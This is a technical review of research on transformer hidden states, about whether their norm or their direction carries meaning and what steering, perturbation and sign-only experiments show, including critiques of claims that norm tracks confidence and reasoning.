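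This cosine measures similarity between predictions, which is narrower than similarity in meaning. Two unrelated sentences can score as nearly identical if "the" is the likely next word in both. The cosine also counts all tokens equally, so tens of thousands of implausible tokens can outweigh the few real candidates. Xu found that these candidates differ mostly along directions that have little effect on the logits as a whole.

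## Experiments that change or remove direction and norm separately

Cosines measure how similar two hidden states are, but they don't show which properties of a state the model uses. To test this, researchers change a state's direction while keeping its norm, or change its norm while keeping its direction, and measure the effect on the output. Three studies from 2026 did versions of this. All three changed states well before the last layer in at least some of their experiments. At those earlier layers, the norm can affect the output even though the final normalisation later removes the overall length.

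### Why rescaling a mid-layer state matters

In most current models, attention and feed-forward blocks each normalise their own input, so rescaling a state doesn't rescale what they add to it. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, write the attention step as

$$h'=h+\mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

and the feed-forward step has the same form.

Suppose a mid-layer state is (4, 0) and the next block adds (0, 3):

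| Scaling of the state | State before the block | State after the block | Angle from the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | 56° |
| Unchanged | (4, 0) | (4, 3) | 37° |
| Doubled | (8, 0) | (8, 3) | 21° |

Halving the state gives the block's update more weight in the sum, and doubling the state gives it less. Either way, the sum points in a new direction, so the next block normalises a different vector and computes a different update. Rescaling a mid-layer state therefore changes its direction after a single block, and an experiment can change the norm alone only at the layer where it intervenes.

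### How norm variation depends on the architecture

Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much norms vary at the layer three quarters of the way through each of seven models, using ten collections of text. Their measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
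| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

The values in the middle column are high partly because the first token in Llama and Qwen models, which serves as an attention sink, can have a far larger norm than the other tokens. A study that pools all positions may therefore mostly measure the difference between the first token and the rest.

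Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that Gemma's norms vary more than those of Llama and Qwen because Gemma normalises the output of each block as well as its input, but they didn't test this. The variation in Gemma also depends heavily on the kind of text. At the last prompt token, it ranged from 17% on biomedical questions to 88% on scientific papers.

### Probes on direction alone and norm alone

Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether a hidden state holds information about a concept in its direction, its norm, or both. They trained linear probes on each state's raw vector, the vector scaled to length 1, and the norm alone. The probes had to distinguish true from false answers (TruthfulQA), positive from negative film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), and toxic from harmless comments (CivilComments). The seven models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters.

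Scaling the states to length 1 never changed a probe's accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. On SST-2, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 92.5% from raw states, 92.4% from unit-length states and 53.4% from the norm alone. Across all models and datasets, the norm-only probes got between 45% and 58%, and guessing gives about 50%.

For most of these models, similar accuracy on raw and unit-length states is weak evidence that norm is unimportant, because scaling every state to length 1 hardly changes the data if norms vary by only 8%. Gemma provides a better test because its norms vary by about half their average. Its probes also had nearly the same accuracy on both versions, but they were less accurate overall, at 58% to 75%.

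A linear probe on a single number can only learn a cut-off, predicting one class above it and the other below. It would miss a norm that was high for both strongly positive and strongly negative reviews and low for lukewarm ones. The result therefore rules out a simple link between norm and which side of a concept a text is on, but provides little evidence about whether norm reflects intensity. It provides no evidence about confidence, which none of the probes were trained to predict.

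### Steering by addition and by rotation

Steering changes hidden states during generation to push the output towards a concept. The usual method adds a fixed vector to each state, which changes both its direction and its norm. If $s$ is a concept direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength, then

$$\|h+\alpha s\|^2=\|h\|^2+2\alpha\,s\cdot h+\alpha^2$$

Suppose a state has norm 20 and we add a steering vector of norm 10. If the two are at right angles, the state's norm rises to 22.4. If their cosine is 0.5, it rises to 26.5, and if their cosine is −0.5, it falls to 17.3. So the same steering vector can lengthen one token's state and shorten another's.

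Several methods rotate the state instead. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, from 2024, reflects a state across a plane and then adjusts its angle, which *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) presents as a cheaper substitute for a true rotation that still keeps the norm. Vu and Nguyen rotate states within a fixed plane, and prefer to do it just after a normalisation layer, where normalisation has already removed differences in overall scale. (According to *Selective Steering* (2026), the projection onto the plane means that their method doesn't actually preserve the norm.)

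*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) reports the largest gains. Its method rotates each state part of the way towards a direction for truthfulness, then restores the state's norm. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 38% to 53%, while two additive methods reached 41% and 42%. It also raised a combined score for truthful and informative free-form answers from 48% to 55%, while one additive method lowered that score to 40% and the other raised it to 50%.

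However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the norm. The rotation method also has a gate that steers a token more strongly when its state points away from the truthful direction, and leaves other tokens unchanged. The additive methods have no such gate, so the gains could come from the gate, the rotation, or both.

### Changing the norm at a fixed angle

Aparin and Gaintseva's steering experiments separate the two effects better. They split a state $h$ into its component along the concept direction $s$ and the rest, whose direction is $v$. They then built a new state with a chosen cosine $\gamma$ to the concept and a chosen norm:

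$$y=\beta\,\|h\|\left(\gamma s+\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,v\right)$$

Setting $\beta$ to 1 keeps the original norm, and setting it to 1.2 raises the norm by 20% without changing the angle. The steering vector $s$ comes from the difference between the average states of the positive and negative examples in 256 pairs. Steering is applied to every token at the layer three quarters of the way through the model.

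They measured fluency by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on ordinary Wikipedia text. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the average change in the task score, such as the share of positive reviews, in percentage points:

| Cosine to the concept | Perplexity, original norm | Perplexity, norm +20% | Task score, original norm | Task score, norm +20% |
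|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, raising the norm cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and the larger norm gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 comparisons. Task scores changed little with the norm, varying by at most 2.5 points across the four values tested, from 0.9 to 1.2.

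But the norm matters mainly when steering has already damaged the text. The 1.8-fold improvement comes from a setting where perplexity is still 84 times the normal level and the task score is worse than with gentler steering. At a cosine of 0.3, the model gets most of the benefit with a perplexity 1.7 times the normal level, and the extra norm makes almost no difference.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer state has more "representational capacity", so it can hold the concept without losing the rest of its content. A more concrete explanation is that rotating a state toward the concept at constant norm shrinks the rest of its content. If the state starts at right angles to the concept, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks that content to $\sqrt{1-0.7^2}$, or 71%, of its original length. Later layers still add updates of about the usual size, so the original content makes up less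 of the final sum. Raising the norm by 20% brings that content back to 86% of its original length.

Adding a vector to reach the same angle keeps the rest of the content at full length and raises the norm by 40%. In the experiments, this matched addition was much more stable than rotation at high strengths. If the main problem with rotation is that it shrinks the rest of the content, the best norm for this starting angle should be about 40% above the original, but the experiments only tested norms up to 20% above it.

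When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same vector to every token, restoring the original norms afterwards made little difference to fluency or task scores. Rotating every token towards the concept by the same angle also kept the norms, but did far more damage at high strengths. Part of the extra damage may occur because adding a fixed vector barely changes the direction of a very long state, such as that of the first token, whereas a fixed rotation turns it as much as any other.

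The angle to one concept direction doesn't fully determine the effect of steering, as the direction of the rest of the state also matters. When they turned that part by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) while keeping the norm and the cosine to the concept constant, perplexity rose by a further 22% or so. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also reports, from experiments with 100 concepts, that results vary between texts even when the steering direction is well aligned with the concept.

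The study used one layer per model, one random seed, and one way of finding concept directions. The best treatment of the norm may also depend on the task. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) steered models away from harmful answers and found that a rotation that keeps the norm was more effective on harmful prompts than a matched additive update. That result concerns success at the task, not fluency under extreme steering. Aparin and Gaintseva also found strict rotation competitive on task success.

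### Rotations and rescalings of equal size

Vardhan and Sai Teja compared direction and norm by damaging each in turn. A fair comparison needs changes of equal size, so they required both to move the state by the same Euclidean distance $\delta$. For rescaling, this means multiplying the state by

$$a=1\pm\frac{\delta}{\|h\|}$$

and for rotation, it means turning the state by the angle

$$\theta=\arccos\left(1-\frac{\delta^2}{2\|h\|^2}\right)$$

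Moving a state with norm 20 by a distance of 5 means multiplying it by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotating it by 14 degrees. Each rescaling lengthened or shortened the state at random, and each rotation turned it towards a random direction at right angles to it.

Their main model was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and uses LayerNorm. They changed the states of all tokens at each layer from 8 to 15. They measured the loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences, and accuracy on 200 sentence pairs such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", where the model should assign the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. Without any changes, the loss was 4.11 and accuracy was 89.5%.

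| Distance $\delta$ | Added loss, rescaling | Added loss, rotation | Accuracy drop, rescaling | Accuracy drop, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 0.70 | 3.76 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.26 | 7.06 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 4.60 | 7.72 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |

Rotation raised the loss more than rescaling did at every distance, and 42.9 times as much at the smallest. But rescaling did more harm to subject–verb agreement. Vardhan and Sai Teja call this a "double dissociation", a term from neuroscience, and conclude that direction and norm have partly different functions. In their account, direction mainly guides attention, while norm adjusts how strongly the model processes information that matters for syntax.

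The factor of 42.9 overstates the contrast because it comes from a distance at which the paper doesn't report accuracy. At a distance of 5, where it reports both loss and accuracy, the loss ratio is 5.4.

Rotated and rescaled states that start equally far from the originals also don't stay equally far. With a starting distance of 5, the rotated states were 124 away by the last layer and the rescaled states only 39. Vardhan and Sai Teja acknowledge this, but also count it as evidence that the network processes errors of direction differently from errors of norm. Another difference is that a random rotation can produce a state whose content wouldn't come from any real text, because hidden states often lie in a narrow cone and most random directions lead out of it.

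Daniel (2024) found that earlier perturbation experiments on GPT-2 used a flawed baseline, because the direction of the change partly subtracted the original activation. A useful check in the Pythia study would be to replace each state's norm or direction with that of a real state from another text.

### Whether the choice of measures produces the crossover

The loss depends on the probability of the token that came next, out of about 50,000, while the agreement test depends only on which of two sentences gets the higher probability. A change can therefore greatly worsen one result and barely affect the other.

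Suppose a model assigns 4% to "run" and 1% to "runs" after "The dogs". If a change cuts both probabilities by a factor of ten, the loss on "run" rises by 2.3, but the model still ranks "run" above "runs". If another change moves them to 2% and 2.5%, the loss rises by only 0.7, but the model now ranks "runs" higher. So one change can raise the loss more while another does more harm to grammatical accuracy, even if the model has no separate system for syntax.

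At a distance of 10, rotation raised the loss to 11.2, worse than assigning every token the same probability (about 10.8), but the model still chose the grammatical sentence 77% of the time. So rotation this large made the model's probabilities useless for predicting text while leaving much of the contrast between two verb forms intact.

The measures alone can't explain why rescaling disrupts that contrast so much, but the random signs might contribute. If rescaling lengthened the states of one sentence in a pair and shortened those of the other, the sentences' probabilities would differ for reasons unrelated to grammar. The paper doesn't specify whether both sentences were rescaled the same way. Researchers could run the same comparison on pairs that differ in a fact or a word's meaning. If rescaling did as much harm there, the effect would not be specific to syntax.

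Vardhan and Sai Teja offer two further arguments for a link between norm and syntax. One is that tokens deeper in a sentence's grammatical tree have slightly longer states. The correlation is 0.142, so depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in norm. Rescaling reduced this correlation to 0.036, while rotation reduced it only to 0.126. The experiment's design makes this difference almost inevitable, because rescaling by random factors scrambles the norms and rotation preserves them at the layer where it is applied. The difference therefore doesn't show that the model uses norm to track grammatical structure.

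The other argument comes from repair experiments, which damaged the states but restored part of the computation to its original values. Restoring the attention outputs undid 28% of the loss from rotation and 15% of the loss from rescaling. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs in layers 8 to 15 undid 14% of the loss from rotation and 30% of the loss from rescaling.

These percentages are hard to interpret as measures of separate routes for direction and norm. Attention and feed-forward blocks get all their input through LayerNorm, so restoring its output restores everything both kinds of block add to the stream. About 70% of the damage from rescaling remained even with that output restored. The remaining damage must come from the rescaled stream itself, in which old content and new updates have the wrong proportions, and from how later layers respond to it.

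### What the part-of-speech probes add

Vardhan and Sai Teja also trained probes to predict each token's part of speech. Probes using the full state were 82.3% accurate, those using only the direction 81.6%, and those using only the norm 29.7%, where chance is 16.7%. The norm contains some grammatical information, but far less than the direction.

In a layer-by-layer version of the test, accuracy averaged over seven layers was 91.6% for the full state, 79.9% for direction and 26.1% for norm. The gap between the full state and direction was about 12 points, compared with 0.7 in the previous version. The norm might add information in combination with direction, but the gap could also come from how the probes were trained. Coordinates of a unit-length vector are much smaller than those of a raw state, and some training methods fit small inputs less closely.

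### Why the result may not carry over to other models

The loss result held in Pythia-1.4B, where rotation did 57 times as much damage as rescaling at a distance of 2, compared with 23 times in the smaller model. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, it did 33 times as much. But in OPT, restoring attention helped more after rescaling than after rotation, the opposite of the pattern in Pythia.

The loss result reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, where rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation. Vardhan and Sai Teja suspect this is because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm. That is possible, but TinyLlama is only one model, and it differs from Pythia in more than its normalisation. RMSNorm and Pythia's LayerNorm also both ignore the overall scale of their input, so it isn't obvious why one would make rescaling so much worse.

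Relative to the norm, the distance of 2 may also be a larger or smaller change in TinyLlama than in Pythia-410M. It is about a tenth of a typical mid-layer norm in Pythia-410M, but the paper gives no typical norm for TinyLlama. Setting the distance to a fixed share of each state's norm would make the models easier to compare.

### Keeping only the signs of the coordinates

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, took the last hidden state, replaced every positive coordinate with 1 and every negative one with −1, and multiplied the result by the unembedding matrix. They did this for 200 prompts in each of four models and checked where the token that the full state ranked first ended up. They also tried keeping the signs of only the 800 largest coordinates:

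| Model | Still ranked first, all signs | Still in the top five, all signs | Still in the top five, 800 largest coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 52% | 80% | 89% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 42% | 67% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 56% | 76% |

With the signs shuffled among the coordinates, the original token never appeared in the top five. Keeping only the signs often left the original token near the top, but in Gemma and Qwen3-32B it changed the model's first choice more than half the time. The scores measure agreement with the model's own prediction, not with the correct continuation.

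According to the heading over this result, sign encodes content and "magnitude encodes confidence". Magnitude here means the absolute size of a single coordinate, not the norm of the whole vector. For example, the states (1, 7) and (5, 5) have the same norm and the same signs, but their coordinates differ in size, which puts them 37 degrees apart. Multiplying all coordinates by the same number would change the norm, but the final normalisation removes that change. The relative sizes of the coordinates remain, and they are part of the direction.

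Keeping only the signs is therefore a test of how much a rough version of the direction is enough for. Every sign vector has the same norm, $\sqrt d$, and its cosine to the original state is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\sum_i|h_i|}{\sqrt d\,\|h\|}$$

If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, the cosine between a vector and the vector of its signs is about 0.80, an angle of 37 degrees. Two random vectors with thousands of coordinates would be almost at right angles, so the signs preserve much of the direction, and shuffling them destroys it. This also helps explain why dropping the smaller coordinates can improve the result. In the Qwen and Gemma models with 4 billion parameters, which have 2,560 coordinates, keeping only the signs of the 800 largest raises the expected cosine to 0.86, because small coordinates are no longer made as large as the others.

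Nalagatla and colleagues summarise the experiment by saying that magnitude marks which coordinates "carry signal". This is a reasonable description, but it isn't a finding about token or answer confidence, because the experiment didn't measure entropy or compare the size of the coordinates with how often the model was right.

The paper tests a confidence score that doesn't use magnitudes. For a question with a fixed list of answers, the method counts how many signs in a late-layer state match the stored pattern for each answer. The confidence score is the gap between the two highest counts. Across eight models, this score separated the method's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.98. But the models answered 95% to 100% of these questions correctly, so the score mostly predicts errors by the sign-counting method rather than errors by the models.

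Nalagatla and colleagues also changed the signs directly to test their causal effect. When they corrupted the subject of a question and then restored only the original signs at one early layer, they typically recovered at least 94% of the lost probability of the answer. Flipping the signs associated with a concept, which changes a state's direction but not its norm, usually lowered the logits of that concept's words by 5 to 24. In Qwen3-32B, the flip worked at layer 60 of 64 but not at layer 48, apparently because the layers in between rebuilt the pattern from earlier text.

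Signs also depend on the choice of coordinate axes, so rotating the residual stream can change many of them without changing the model's predictions. The method's success therefore depends on the axes that training happened to produce, and perhaps on the outlier coordinates along them.

### Readable information, causal effects and fluency

How accurately a probe reads a property from a state poorly predicts what happens when the state is changed. Norm alone predicted sentiment barely better than chance and part of speech only modestly better. Yet rescaling alone reduced Pythia's agreement accuracy from 89.5% to 69%. Rotation increased Pythia's loss the most, but a probe could still read part of speech from the rotated direction with 79.9% accuracy, a drop of only 1.7 points.

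The norm of a mid-layer state can affect the model's output even if it contains little information about the text, because it sets how much weight the state has relative to the updates that later layers add. A rotation can leave one property easy to read while disturbing thousands of other directions that later layers use.

A model can have the intended concept in its hidden states and still produce poor text, so fluency is a separate question. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, the angle to the concept had a large effect on both the task score and perplexity, while the norm mainly affected perplexity under strong steering. When steering a model, it therefore makes sense to choose the angle first and adjust the norm only if the text starts to break down.

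None of these experiments tests whether a larger norm means more confidence. Higher perplexity doesn't necessarily mean lower confidence, because a model that is confidently wrong also has high perplexity. A direct test would rescale mid-layer states and record both the entropy and the accuracy of the predictions. In the closest evidence available, rescaling Pythia-410M's states by roughly 5% at eight successive layers raised the average loss by only 0.009. Small differences in norm therefore seem to have little effect on the quality of its predictions, although some predictions could have become sharper and others flatter without changing the average much.

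## What the norm of a hidden state tracks

The final normalisation removes a hidden state's norm, but that norm could still correlate with confidence in a trained model. It also varies with layer, position in the text, token type and model architecture, any of which can create or hide such a correlation. In a 2026 study of late-layer norms in reasoning models, larger norms were associated with less certain next-token predictions.

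### Growth with depth

*Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* (Heimersheim and Turner, 2023) measured the norm after each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Between layers 5 and 41, it grew by about 4.5% per layer, or nearly fivefold in total. Most of the other models tested also had long stretches of exponential growth. In GPT-2 small, the norm grew faster than exponentially, while in some models from the research group EleutherAI it fell at some layers.

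Some growth follows from addition alone. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that a layer lengthens the state even if its output is at right angles to the state. If the embedding and every layer's output had length 1 and were all at right angles, the norm after $l$ layers would be $\sqrt{1+l}$. It would grow by a factor of only 2.6 between layers 5 and 41, so adding unrelated vectors of equal length can't explain the growth in GPT-2 XL. If outputs are at right angles to the state, growth of 4.5% per layer requires each output to be about 30% as long as the state.

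Heimersheim and Turner think the growth occurs because layers can't easily delete old information. Each block receives a normalised input, which shows a component's share of the state but not its absolute size. To erase a component of size 10, the block would have to write exactly −10, but its input would be the same if the whole state were twice as large. It is easier to write new information at a slightly larger scale, so that it outweighs the old. The weights fit this account fairly well. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. Between layers 30 and 43, later feed-forward blocks also gave longer outputs for random input vectors of fixed size, although these outputs were much longer than the ones real hidden states produce.

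Norms from different layers are therefore not comparable as measures of confidence. If a model's intermediate predictions also sharpen with depth, pooling the layers would produce a correlation between norm and confidence even if there were none within any single layer.

The growth also depends on the architecture. *SiameseNorm* (2026) notes that post-norm models, which normalise the residual stream after each addition, control its scale. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several ways to limit the growth in pre-norm models, the more common kind, including scaling down each block's input and normalising its output.

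Figliolia and Millidge build a model in which the norm sets token confidence. The model stores direction and norm separately and passes only the direction to its layers. When a layer rotates the direction by an angle $\theta$, the stored norm grows by a factor of $1/\cos\theta$. The output step multiplies the cosine between the final direction and each token vector by the stored norm. The norm therefore acts as an inverse temperature, so more rotation produces sharper predictions, other things being equal. Norms were larger in deeper versions of the model. Figliolia and Millidge interpret this as a sign of more confident predictions, but larger norms do not establish that the added confidence is justified.

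### Very long states at the first token

In many models, the first token's hidden state has the largest norm. A few of its coordinates reach a thousand or more times the typical size, which researchers call massive activations. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports values of around 3,000, concentrated in three particular coordinates in each of the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models it studies.

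Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write them into the residual stream, and one or a few blocks near the end of the network cancel them by writing almost exactly the opposite values. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they appear in layer 7 and disappear in layers 35 and 36. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a single coordinate in the input to one feed-forward block controls whether a token develops massive activations.

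Massive activations help create attention sinks. Suppose the first token's state is (3000, −2000, 1, 2) in one text and (3000, −2000, −2, 1) in another. After normalisation the two are almost identical, so attention heads have a constant target. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), earlier research found that massive activations don't form if the architecture includes explicit learned biases for attention.

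These states are long for a reason that has little to do with the text, so their norm can't reflect how certain the model is about what comes next. Changes to the architecture can also shrink them. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the largest coordinate in a Pythia-410M model was 17,536, compared with 378 in a version that multiplies the attention output by a learned gate. A small pilot in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) replaced the plain running sum with a weighted selection of earlier layers' outputs. The average largest value fell from 97.9 to 38.9, but attention sinks did not weaken. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model can predict text just as well without either the very large values or attention sinks.

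The first token can have massive activations, and the prediction made there is usually very uncertain because no text comes before it. A study that includes this position could find that hidden states with larger norms go with more uncertainty because of this token alone. Dropping the first token may not remove the effect, since delimiters such as full stops can also have massive activations.

### Word frequency and information gain

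In word2vec, a word's squared norm tracks how much the frequencies of the words around it differ from those in the whole corpus. But Oyama and colleagues found that word frequency distorts both quantities. When they shuffled the corpus, which removes any real link between a word and its neighbours, the measured difference remained large for rare words. This is because a word that occurs ten times has too few neighbours to match the overall frequencies closely.

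To correct for this, they subtracted a baseline from each word's squared norm, using a value near the bottom of the range for words of similar frequency. The corrected norm separated proper nouns from verbs with an AUROC of 0.84, up from 0.66. Frequency had therefore hidden much of the relation between norm and how informative a word is.

Their extension to language models seems to support the idea that norm is confidence. For a hidden vector $h$ with average $\bar h$,

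$$2\,\mathrm{KL}\approx(h-\bar h)^\top G\,(h-\bar h)$$

where KL is the divergence of the prediction from overall token frequencies and $G$ is the covariance matrix of the token rows, weighted by frequency. Among predictions of equally common tokens, a sharper one has a larger divergence, so the quantity on the right should grow with confidence.

However, $h$ is the vector that enters the dot product, so it has already passed through the final normalisation. In their tests on language models, Oyama and colleagues measured its squared distance from the state whose prediction was closest to the overall frequencies. If two vectors both have norm $R$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, their squared distance is $2R^2(1-\cos\theta)$, which for fixed $R$ depends only on the angle. This is inexact here because the learned gain lets the norms vary, but in a transformer the result is closer to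 a claim about direction than about the norm of the raw state.

Macocco and colleagues linked outlier dimensions to frequent words. The large coordinates in these dimensions can account for much of a last-layer state's norm, which is another reason to control for frequency.

### A theorem about norm and reasoning

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Norm*, propose that the norm of a late-layer state indicates how intensely a model is reasoning. They studied Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama models trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. These models write out intermediate steps before answering.

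Their theorem is about sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

$$h\approx\sum_i z_i d_i,\qquad z_i\ge0$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, and $z_i$ is its activation. For each question, the researchers generated one response with written reasoning and one without. They called a feature a reasoning feature if its average activation was much higher in the response with reasoning.

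The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The feature directions have length 1 and are nearly at right angles to each other.
- The autoencoder reconstructs hidden states with little error.
- The average state with reasoning is the average state without it plus a reasoning component, and the two are nearly at right angles.
- One set of features represents the reasoning component, and an almost entirely separate set represents the rest.

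If these hold, the total increase in reasoning-feature activation is proportional, up to constant factors, to

$$\sqrt{\|\bar h_{\text{think}}\|^2-\|\bar h_{\text{non}}\|^2}$$

where $\bar h_{\text{think}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{non}}$ are the average states of the two responses.

The proof is based on Pythagoras's theorem. Zhang and colleagues measured a norm of 186.1 for the base component and 116.9 for the reasoning component, with a cosine of 0.057 between them. Their sum has a norm of about 225, so reasoning lengthens the average state by roughly a fifth. This increase depends heavily on the angle between the components, and with a cosine of −0.31 the sum would be no longer than the base.

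With these figures, the squared norms differ by about 16,100. The average reconstruction error was 8.7%. If that is a share of the norm, the theorem's allowance for error is about 16,800, which exceeds the difference, so the lower bound guarantees nothing. The relation could still hold in practice because errors rarely take their worst possible values. The proof also weakens the guarantee by treating the number of active features as a constant, since small overlaps among hundreds of features can add up.

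The theorem also doesn't cover the norms of individual tokens. The states (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have norm 5, but their average is (3, 0), with norm 3. A response could therefore contain states with larger norms and still have an average with a smaller norm if the states point in more varied directions. The later experiments use individual norms, so the theorem doesn't support their results.

### Correlations with reasoning features and entropy

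Zhang and colleagues report these Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of raw values:

| Model | Norm and reasoning features | Norm and final output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The correlations between the norm and reasoning features pool data from all layers. Both quantities rise steeply in the last quarter of the network, so they would correlate even if they were unrelated within each layer. The autoencoder also produces part of the correlation, because doubling a hidden state roughly doubles the activation of every active feature when the autoencoder's biases are small.

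The correlations between norm and entropy cover only the last quarter of layers. They are positive, so hidden states with larger norms tend to go with flatter predictions, the opposite of what we would expect if a larger norm meant more confidence. Zhang and colleagues explain this by noting that high-entropy tokens are often decision points, where several continuations of the reasoning are plausible.

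Token type could explain much of the positive correlation between norm and entropy. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, the words with notably high norms included "if", "then", "so" and "but". More continuations are plausible after such words than after the second half of a long word. If connectives have higher norms for some other reason, norm would correlate with entropy across a text but not among different occurrences of "but". The paper reports no control for token type or position. Entropy neurons, which flatten the prediction by increasing the norm, would also produce a positive correlation, but only in the last layer or so.

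The paper's two explanations for why training would produce longer states have problems too. One is an analogy with image classifiers, in which a larger norm gives larger differences between logits, but in a model with a final normalisation, lengthening the last state leaves the logits unchanged. The analogy would also predict lower entropy at high norms, contrary to the table. The other is that uncertain tokens receive larger training updates, which lengthen their states over time. This fits the sign of the correlation, but the gradient formula behind it omits the normalisation. With the normalisation included, the gradient is at right angles to the last hidden state, so it directly pushes the state to rotate but not to lengthen.

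### What happens when researchers shrink the longest states

To test whether high-norm states matter for the answer, Zhang and colleagues multiplied them by 0.1 in the last quarter of layers. In control runs, they did the same to an equal share of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-14B on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

| Share of tokens shrunk | AIME, high norm | AIME, random | GSM8K, high norm | GSM8K, random |
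|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 66.3% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.5% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 92.3% | 95.1% |
| 1% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 86.1% | 90.3% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 33.6% | 61.3% |

Shrinking high-norm states did more damage in nearly every comparison across seven models. The difference was often smaller in the Llama models. In the 8-billion-parameter one, shrinking 5% of states lowered GSM8K accuracy from 88% to 80% for high-norm tokens and to 86% for random ones. (For Qwen3-32B, the control scores appear to be in the wrong columns, but they show the same pattern once matched to the right benchmarks.)

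In one example, the model had to work out how much money three friends shared. When 271 of 2,048 tokens, chosen at random, were shrunk, its text filled with stray foreign words and symbols, but it still reached the correct total of $120. When only 91 high-norm tokens were shrunk, its text broke into fragments before it finished the calculation.

This is good evidence that the model is sensitive to changes at these positions, but weaker evidence that the norm itself matters. Multiplying a state by 0.1 gives every later update ten times its usual weight in the sum, which changes the state's direction. Even shrinking a random 1% of states cut AIME accuracy by a third. Researchers could test whether the extra length is needed by shortening the long states only to the typical norm for their layer.

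The random control also isn't matched for entropy or token type. Damage at an uncertain decision point is more likely to change the chosen word than damage in the middle of a predictable phrase. Massive activations might also contribute. Sun and colleagues found that they last almost to the end of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, so they are present in most of the layers where states were shrunk. Zhang and colleagues don't discuss them, but if their rule selected any tokens with massive activations, some of the damage may have come from disrupted attention sinks.

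### Choosing the answer with the highest norm

Zhang and colleagues also used norms to choose among several answers to the same question. Accuracy was higher for the selected answers than for the average of eight runs:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0% → 66.7% | 95.4% → 96.2% | 67.9% → 71.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.7% → 66.7% | 95.9% → 96.1% | 71.1% → 75.1% |
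| Qwen3-32B | 70.8% → 73.3% | 96.4% → 96.8% | 77.8% → 82.5% |
| Llama-70B | 63.3% → 66.7% | 94.3% → 95.1% | 74.6% → 79.3% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain in that column is two more correct answers. The gains on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, are more convincing.

The paper defines the score in three ways, so it is hard to say what it measures. In the main text, the score is the sum of the norms of all output tokens over the upper two-thirds of the layers. In one appendix, it is the sum of the heights of norm peaks in the last third of the response, using only the deepest quarter of the layers. In another, the default score is the number of peaks divided by the number of tokens.

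Only the last definition controls for answer length. Under the first, a longer answer can score higher despite a smaller average norm. An answer of 1,000 tokens with an average norm of 200 scores 200,000 per layer, while an answer of 2,000 tokens with an average norm of 180 scores 360,000. Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger total norms on harder benchmarks to longer responses. In a test on Qwen3-4B, summing the norms worked about as well as counting peaks per token. They compare their method with scores based on token confidence, rather than with the more natural baseline of choosing the longest or shortest answer. They report that it consistently beats choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability, although the table they cite for this uses the average of eight runs as the baseline. In their tests, DeepConf, which filters or weights answers by token confidence, did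 better than their method on one set of reasoning puzzles and much worse on MMLU-Pro.

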